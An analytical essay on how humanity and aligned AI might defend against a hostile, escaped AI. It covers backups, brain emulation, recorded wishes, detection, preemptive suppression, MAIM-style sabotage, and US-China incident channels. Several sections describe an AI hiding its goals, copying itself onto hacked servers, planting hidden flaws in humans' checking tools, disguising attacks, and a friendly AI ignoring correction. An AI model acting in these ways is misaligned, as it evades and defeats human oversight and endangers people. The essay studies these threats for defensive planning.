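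Christiano notes that someone who cared only about the long-run future would accept sacrifices like these more readily. A century in a vault would matter little to someone planning for billions of years, as long as they were likely to wake up. Most people also care about their children growing up and what they will do next summer. Much of the defensive burden may therefore come from what people want in the meantime. If storage became safe and optional, those who cared most about the distant future would be the hardest to threaten, and their values might gradually gain influence.

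### Minds on computers

A *brain emulation* is a computer program that reproduces a brain's wiring and activity in physical detail. If it preserved a person's memories and character, that person could have backups, much as a rival AI does. Buterin imagines people replacing their bodies with robots and continuously sending backups to a different brand of robot on Mars. Killing a person who had an up-to-date backup might then erase only their most recent memories.

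Nobody has emulated the brain of any particular animal, let alone a person. The table gives the state of the work and optimistic estimates from *Building Brains on a Computer* by Schons, who led a year-long review of the field.

| Brain | Neurons | What researchers have built | First convincing emulation | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | A full wiring diagram, and a model that reproduces feeding and grooming | In three to eight years | About $100 million |
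| Mouse | 70 million | Models of single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex | 2030s | About $1 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | A simplified simulation with mostly guessed wiring | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

Schons allows that costs could be ten times as high, and that the mouse could be delayed by another ten years and humans by another 20 to 50. Researchers at Fudan University ran the human simulation in 2024 on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI). It ran at 1/120th of normal speed, taking around ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain activity. They estimated the wiring from a scan of one author's brain at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell.

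Even the emulation of a fly's brain is far from complete. In September 2026 a new wiring diagram of a male fly's nervous system inspired many online demonstrations, including a virtual fly that played the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had learned one track and could not play others. A wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but omits much of what determines their effect, such as each connection's exact strength and how long signals take to cross it. Researchers normally get this information by recording living brains, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) notes that nobody has recorded the whole brain of any organism at single-cell resolution.

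Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because it will combine data from many people. It could be valuable to science, but it would not save any particular person.

Advanced AI could speed up brain emulation, but slicing, staining and scanning a brain would still take time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo written with help from an AI model, estimates that emulating a person would take at least about a year after artificial general intelligence arrives. Scanning one brain within a year might require 16,000 microscopes, with components costing $1–2 billion, and would destroy the brain. Like storage, copying therefore requires trusting an unproven procedure, because the original dies before anyone knows whether the copy works.

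The copy might also be subtly wrong. The memo expresses more confidence in researchers' ability to model how neurons fire over a few seconds than how connections change over days and weeks. Small chemical differences, such as those from drugs or lack of sleep, alter memory and mood. A copy with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble the original at first and then gradually diverge, as a person can change over a long course of medication.

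Protecting everyone this way would be far beyond today's computers. The memo estimates that each emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, and that all the AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. Running eight billion would take four million times as many chips, or about 22 doublings. Even storing one person's idle backup of three petabytes would cost about $700,000 a year at the memo's cloud storage price. Researchers might find much more compact ways to represent a mind, but the author could not say how well these would preserve a person over months or years.

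People disagree about whether even a perfect copy would be the same person. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, argues that preserving a brain and later uploading the mind is a cure for death. On this view, a person survives if their memories and character continue, whatever the brain is made of. The usual objection, found in Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, is that the original might regard the copy as a new and independent being. If scanning left the original alive, that person would be unlikely to agree to die just because a copy existed. A defender of uploading can answer that both would be continuations of the earlier person, each with its own life to lose from then on.

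An aligned AI could not wait for philosophers to settle whether a copy is the same person. Suppose it would concede up to 20 units to prevent a killing, and its principal thinks there is a 50% chance that a copy of the victim would be the same person. With perfect backups, the limit would fall to about 10. If people were certain that a copy was someone else, backups would do little to weaken threats against their lives. Copying therefore gives the most protection to people who already accept Hayworth's view, and many others would refuse to be copied.

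Copies would also give a rival something new to steal. In *AI 2027*, robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies for later study or revival. A crueller AI could run a stolen copy and make it suffer for longer than any human lifetime. With a million chips, it could do this to 50 copies at once, at the memo's estimate of 20,000 chips each. It could also test lies and threats on a copy until it found one likely to work on the original.

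A stolen copy would be a poor hostage, however, because the rival could accept a ransom and secretly keep a duplicate, and nobody could prove that it had deleted them all. If paying would not make the copy any safer, the aligned AI should pay nothing. The copy might suffer anyway, and a rival would still have reason to steal one if it expected a frightened family to overrule the AI.

Encryption would make idle backups harder to exploit. Suppose the AI splits the key to a backup into five parts, any three of which can unlock it. If a rival has an independent 10% chance of stealing each part, it has less than a 1% chance of getting at least three. Splitting the key also protects against loss, because the rival would have to destroy at least three parts to make the backup useless. But a copy has to be unlocked while it is running, so people who lived as software would remain exposed.

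### Recorded wishes

People could also leave a record of what they wanted, for their AI to follow if they died. Governments already do something similar on a small scale. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell the commanders of nuclear submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government.

A letter can cover a few situations, but an AI acting for humanity might have to make decisions for billions of years. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a more general kind of record. *Indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means describing a way to work out what is good, so that nobody has to list the answers in advance. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a short version, in which the value of a possible world *w* is

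*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

Christiano wanted a definition precise enough to write as a computer program. The program would use data about a person's brain to define a mathematical model of that person. It would then place the model in an imaginary setting with almost unlimited time and computing power to think. The model's final answer would determine the AI's goal. No real computer could finish running this program, so the AI would have to estimate the answer.

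A definition like this would make an AI's instructions much less fragile. It refers to the person at the time of the recording, so killing them or changing their mind later would not alter the goal. Christiano didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

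This approach could go wrong if an AI is capable enough to gain power but unable to reason well about such an abstract definition. The imagined person would also be in circumstances unlike any a human has experienced. In the comments on his 2019 essay, Christiano allowed that even he might become selfish on reflection and come to oppose his present values.

Current technology could produce a rougher record. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind*, an October 2026 survey of attempts to outlive the body, lists software "mindclones" as available only in unconscious form. An unconscious record would be enough if it predicted what the person would have wanted. The memo on brain emulation similarly argues that language models already contain a rich picture of human values and that researchers can interview living people without harming them.

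AI can also learn to predict an individual from measurements of its brain and behaviour, at least in a very simple setting. *Claude开始克隆大脑了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, describes an experiment by Gabriel Ocana-Santero of Oxford University. A mouse with an electrode in its brain sat in a dark box surrounded by screens, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 chose what the mouse saw and heard. Claude predicted each reaction, compared the prediction with what happened, and adjusted its model of the mouse, running 2,185 trials on the third night alone. The resulting "digital mouse" imitated the real one's movements quite closely. Predicting what a person would decide about the distant future is much harder than predicting how a mouse reacts to lights and sounds.

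Interviewing everyone would be cheap. An AI that interviewed each person for ten hours and did a third of the talking would produce about 45,000 tokens per person. Tokens are the word fragments that AI companies charge for. At $30 per million tokens, the upper price in the memo, interviewing eight billion people would cost about $11 billion, or roughly 0.01% of a year's world output. Processing people's answers would cost extra.

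A record would let the AI carry on without people, which would remove one motive for killing everyone. But a rival that wanted concessions could still threaten living people, and an AI that loved them would have as much reason as before to give in. A good record might make the AI bolder on behalf of humanity's long-run goals, but it should not make the AI more willing to let people die.

Most people would probably accept a record more easily than the other measures, since making one would take only a few hours and they could go on living normally. The main drawback is the risk to privacy. A detailed account of what someone loves and fears would help a rival manipulate or threaten them, so the AI would have to guard these records almost as carefully as it would guard copies of their minds.

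The record would also need a rule for when it takes effect. If it replaced living people too easily, a rival could trigger it by cutting communications to make the AI believe everyone was dead. Someone who preferred the record to the public's current wishes might have a motive to kill people. A safer rule would let any surviving group overrule the record. Five thousand people in a refuge could then correct a mistake in it, but they could also discard what eight billion dead people had wanted.

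## Stopping the attacker first

Respirators, shelters and backups limit the harm an attack can do. The aligned side could instead let people live as they do now and remove any AI that could harm them. Christiano's essay on strategy-stealing ends by noting that a large majority doesn't have to copy everything a minority does, because it can stop the minority instead.

If stopping the attacker first works, people remain fragile but nobody is left to exploit it, and the defensive burden shrinks to finding and stopping rivals. Suppose the aligned side has 99 units of resources, the rival has 1, and destroying one unit of the rival's resources takes 10. The aligned side can destroy the rival completely and have 89 units left. If each side had 50 units, destroying the rival would take 500, far more than the aligned side has. As with protection, the amount the aligned side can use per unit depends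 on how many times larger it is than the rival.

Delay can leave the aligned side without enough resources to suppress its rival. In the first example, the aligned side has enough to destroy at most 9.9 units of the rival's resources. If the rival's resources doubled every month while the aligned side's stayed the same, the rival would pass that limit in a little over three months.

### What a majority needs

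The aligned side has to detect the rival, reach it, and do both before the rival has a weapon that deters attack. If each of these three requirements had an independent 80% chance of being met, all three would be met about half the time.

An AI that hides its goals may be harder to detect than one that hides its servers, because it can keep working openly. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post about *AI 2027* suggested that learning to evaluate whether an AI is aligned might matter more than learning to build an aligned one.

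Even a good test would flag many harmless systems. Suppose one AI in 1,000 is unaligned, and a test catches 95% of unaligned AIs but also wrongly flags 2% of aligned ones. Among 1,000 AIs, it would flag about 20 aligned systems along with the unaligned one. These mistakes would be tolerable if people responded by pausing and inspecting every flagged system, but people would need much better evidence to justify bombing data centres.

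The rival is harder to destroy if it has copied itself. If the aligned side has an independent 95% chance of destroying each copy, its chance of destroying all of them is 60% with ten copies and 8% with fifty. Separate hiding places protect the rival in the same way that separate refuges protect humanity. But the surviving copies would still need chips to run on, so the aligned side could contain them by controlling the chips.

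Timing matters because, as Shulman argued, a weapon that could kill most people might deter governments from attacking an AI's servers. Let *r* be the chance that the rival eventually attacks people if the aligned side leaves it alone, and *a* the chance that an attempt to destroy it fails and provokes that attack. Let *H* be the harm from the attack, and *M* the other costs of living with the rival, such as concessions. Ignoring the cost of the attempt itself, the aligned side should try to destroy the rival if

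*aH* < *rH* + *M*.

If *r* = 10%, *H* = 100 and *M* = 8, the aligned side can accept up to an 18% chance of provoking the attack. If *H* = 10,000, it can accept barely more than 10%. When the possible harm is that large, avoiding concessions hardly matters, and an attempt makes sense only if it is about as safe for people as waiting.

If the rival expects to be attacked as soon as the aligned side finds it, it has a reason to attack people first, so a known policy of suppression could raise *r*. The best time to stop a rival is therefore early, when it has few servers and no weapon, but that is also when there is the least evidence that it is dangerous.

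### A strike nobody sees coming

One reader of Christiano's essay objected that humans cannot answer a concealed first strike by copying it. The reader imagined a duel between two equally fast cowboys, in which one shoots first and the other learns too late that shooting first was the winning strategy. An unaligned AI might similarly hide, then kill everyone except a few loyal servants in a single strike. Humans could use overwhelming force against the AI, but only if they knew it existed.

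Another commenter replied, correctly, that strategy-stealing requires only an equally good strategy, not imitation. But equally good strategies can have terrible results. Suppose all 100 players in Christiano's opening example secretly plan to destroy the other 99, and each is equally likely to strike first. The winner is human 99% of the time, so humans keep a 99% expected share of influence, even though only one group survives and nearly everyone else is killed.

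The human groups would do far better to leave each other alone and strike only the AI. But they have to find it first, whereas the AI already knows where people live. This gives the AI an advantage even if both sides have the same weapons.

The reader guessed that a hostile group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning with existing technology, but offered no calculation. An AI that still depended on human labour would also need far more than a few loyal servants. The objection is strongest when the rival has automated its supplies without anyone noticing. It means a majority cannot wait for an attack before looking for attackers.

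### Sheep and wolves

A permanent search for hostile AI would be a kind of policing, which Buterin wants to rely on less. He argues that defensive technology should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". People who worry that new technology will let small groups destroy the world often conclude that a single dominant power must watch everyone. Buterin thinks such surveillance cannot work in a world without a dominant power, partly because of the *security dilemma*, in which one country's steps to protect itself frighten others into arming.

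Buterin also warns that a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence and use it to attack. Armour seems safer in this respect, since a hijacker could do much more damage with a network of armed drones than with air filters. Relying on one dominant AI carries a similar risk, because nobody else would have the means to resist it if it turned out to be misaligned.

This preference is still compatible with some restrictions on attackers. Buterin favours slowing the development of superintelligent AI, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and insists that the treaty cover military projects too. Some of the technology that protects hardware from hackers would also help inspectors check that countries were complying.

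Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better when people have the choice, but thinks that sometimes they don't. Societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because they couldn't feasibly armour everyone so well that nobody could kill them. Kokotajlo would decide case by case, and thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned. It might be acceptable for weaker ones to be misaligned.

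The comparison with murder shows that hunting attackers can be practical, but police usually investigate a murder after it has happened. Society survives the murders that police fail to prevent, and the threat of prison deters some others. Catching a hostile AI after it had killed most of humanity would be little use. AI police would have to prevent nearly every such attack and be stronger than the attackers, which is why Kokotajlo cares most about the most powerful AIs.

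People can use both approaches. If policing stops 90% of attempted attacks and protection defeats 80% of the rest, only 2% succeed. Protection also makes policing less dangerous. In the earlier example, if protection cut the harm of an attack from 100 to 20 and nothing else changed, the aligned side could accept up to a 50% chance of provoking the rival, instead of 18%.

If there were several hostile AIs, humans might also recruit one against the others. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagined offering one AI 80% of all future resources to defeat two others. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce the deal or check that it was genuine, and that the AI would put hidden flaws in any tools it gave them for checking. A capable aligned AI could do some of the checking, but humans would still have given 80% of future resources to an AI that did not care about them, a worse result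 than most of the burdens considered so far.

Buterin and Kokotajlo both oppose the idea that building one dominant AI is the only way forward. Kokotajlo would prefer countries to govern AI development together, through a body dominant only in the sense that the United Nations Security Council is, and thinks there is a reasonably promising way to do this even if attack generally beats defence. Noah Weinberger, a politics student, doubts that a treaty on this could have much force, because China and the United States can each veto the Council's resolutions.

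### Defenders who follow the rules

A side able to hunt its rivals might still be unwilling to do it. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes (2022) argues that good artificial general intelligence (AGI) would fail to protect the world from bad AGI in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the good AGI may have too few resources, and people may not trust it enough to let it act. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies would solve these problems.

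The remaining options are drastic. Someone could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. People could let a friendly AGI defend them even though they couldn't correct it. Or, after an AI disaster, they could build an enormous system to defend against all AGIs. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to succeed at any of these, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGI is hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use it aggressively, and mistakes could be catastrophic.

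This reluctance is especially a problem for the aligned side because it may come from the same caution that made its AI aligned. A company that tests its own AI carefully is probably also wary of breaking into a competitor's data centre. A friendly AI that ignored correction would not have to wait for the company's permission, but people could not stop it if it misjudged what they wanted. Waiting for a disaster before acting is also a poor plan if the disaster might kill the people who were supposed to respond.

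The law would turn some of this reluctance into a duty. The people or companies that control an aligned AI are liable for what it does, so it has to act within the law. It usually cannot enter someone's computer to remove a hostile program without their consent. Police might be able to act without consent, but only in their own jurisdiction and perhaps only if the program was breaking the law. A hostile AI could copy itself onto any server it hacked and hire helpers with stolen money. If it could take over without breaking any law, a lawful defender might have no right to stop it.

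A lawful defender may gain funding, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities in return. A government that supported it could order every data centre in the country to search for the hostile program, whereas a hacker would have to break into them one at a time.

Whether this makes up for the restrictions depends largely on speed. If the hostile AI doubled its number of copies every day and a court order took a week, there would be 128 times as many copies when the order arrived. Lawmakers could approve some responses in advance, such as disconnecting any machine running a known hostile model. Broader powers would be more useful but more dangerous, since an AI with standing permission to enter people's computers could abuse it.

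Legal limits can increase the defensive burden by giving the rival more time to threaten people. They are not part of the burden itself, because a lawful AI would have to obey them even if people could not be harmed.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Governments have more freedom than companies to use force, and some have already sabotaged projects they considered dangerous. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of similar attacks could stop countries from racing to build superintelligence. It calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

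Suppose one country tries to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others. Its competitors will be at its mercy if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone will be in danger if it doesn't, so they have a reason to disable the project either way. A government that expects this has less reason to begin. A competitor could start by spying on the project, then secretly interfere with the AI's training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres or their power supply, first with software and then with missiles, or threaten something unrelated to AI.

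Stopping the attacker first works only if data centres are hard to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, while insiders and hackers could still sabotage them. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences, and to build them far from cities. This would leave computers exposed instead of people, which is much better for anyone trying to protect a population.

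Fear of losing control of an AI is one reason to sabotage its development, and sabotage could prevent anyone from finishing it. Once an AI has escaped, it has no government behind it to threaten, and it may not care if an attack destroys some of its copies. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence requires rational actors, and fear that people might never regain control if even one powerful AI got loose. The threat of sabotage could still help indirectly, for example by deterring a government from giving an escaped AI a safe place to run in exchange for advanced technology.

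To stop terrorists and other rogue actors, the proposal relies on denying them chips and AI models. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences and would have to record who received each chip. Chips could report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and officials could use satellite images to look for undeclared data centres. These controls would also make it harder for an escaped AI to build a secret headquarters. They would do less to stop it from running on hacked chips in an ordinary data centre, because the chips would still be where they were supposed to be.

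Sabotage could also hurt the aligned side. A superintelligence that obeyed one government would frighten that government's rivals about as much as an uncontrolled one, so they would have reason to sabotage it too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the resulting stalemate to delay superintelligence, which would be useful while nobody knew how to align it. But if an unaligned AI had already escaped, sabotage might destroy the system best able to protect people from it.

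### Cooperation in late 2026

An escaped AI might also set governments against each other by disguising its attacks as theirs. Governments might misread even an attack that wasn't disguised. A text from Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre in Beijing, warns that they could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. They would then need a quick way to ask each other what had happened.

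In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also planned more talks on AI for November and a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Economic officials had discussed early warnings of potential AI threats before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. An early warning could help if one country noticed an escaped AI spreading into the other.

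The governments' shared interest is clearest when neither controls the threat. Semafor reported that when the United States announced plans for talks in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as keeping AI models away from non-state actors. An AI acting on its own would be an unusual non-state actor, and both governments would want to stop it. They would be less likely to cooperate if each suspected the other of controlling the AI.

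Political support for stronger measures is uncertain. President Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails while the first round of U.S.-China talks on them took place (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In November, Bessent announced that Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

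These agreements fall far short of a joint effort to suppress hostile AI. The incident channel would let governments exchange warnings, but as announced it would not let them inspect each other's data centres or require them to shut anything down. Human involvement in military decisions could prevent an AI from starting a war by mistake, but it could also slow the response to a hostile AI unless people had decided in advance which responses to allow.

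### Suppression as tyranny

If governments built a system that could find and stop any hostile AI, they might use it for much more. In the July 2025 talk, Carlsmith called constraining competition the classic answer to rivals whose values give them an advantage. For instance, people could ban the creation of locust-like AIs, or limit how far anyone could expand or build up military power. Carlsmith found this scary and compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

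Carlsmith warned that people who support such control may not get the version they have in mind. It could become totalitarian or hold back growth and discovery, like a monopoly that crushes newcomers. It would also have to survive conflicts among the people or AIs in charge, as well as unforeseen changes. Its values might drift until it suppressed the people it was meant to protect.

A commenter on the talk gave an extreme example of how much policing might be necessary. Physicists have speculated about *vacuum decay*, a process that would spread through space and destroy everything it reached. If someone with few resources could trigger it, police might have to be everywhere. An engineered pathogen poses a similar problem on Earth, because a small laboratory could endanger the whole world.

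Despite these dangers, Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint, at least on locust-like values. According to one estimate in the comments, there is about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, so leaving locust-like AIs alone would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation. If suppression removed this loss completely, it would be worthwhile only if it had less than a 20% chance of leading to a tyranny that destroyed all the value, or less than a 40% chance of one that destroyed half.

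The same figures would not apply to people living on Earth now. They are within easy reach of a hostile AI, so leaving it alone could be much more dangerous, and they might reasonably accept tighter control. That control could still be narrow, because inspectors can track large collections of AI chips without reading anyone's messages, and most people would hardly notice them. Keeping it narrow would become harder if AI grew more efficient. If a dangerous AI that once needed 1,000 chips could run on ten, inspectors would have to check offices and homes as well as data centres.
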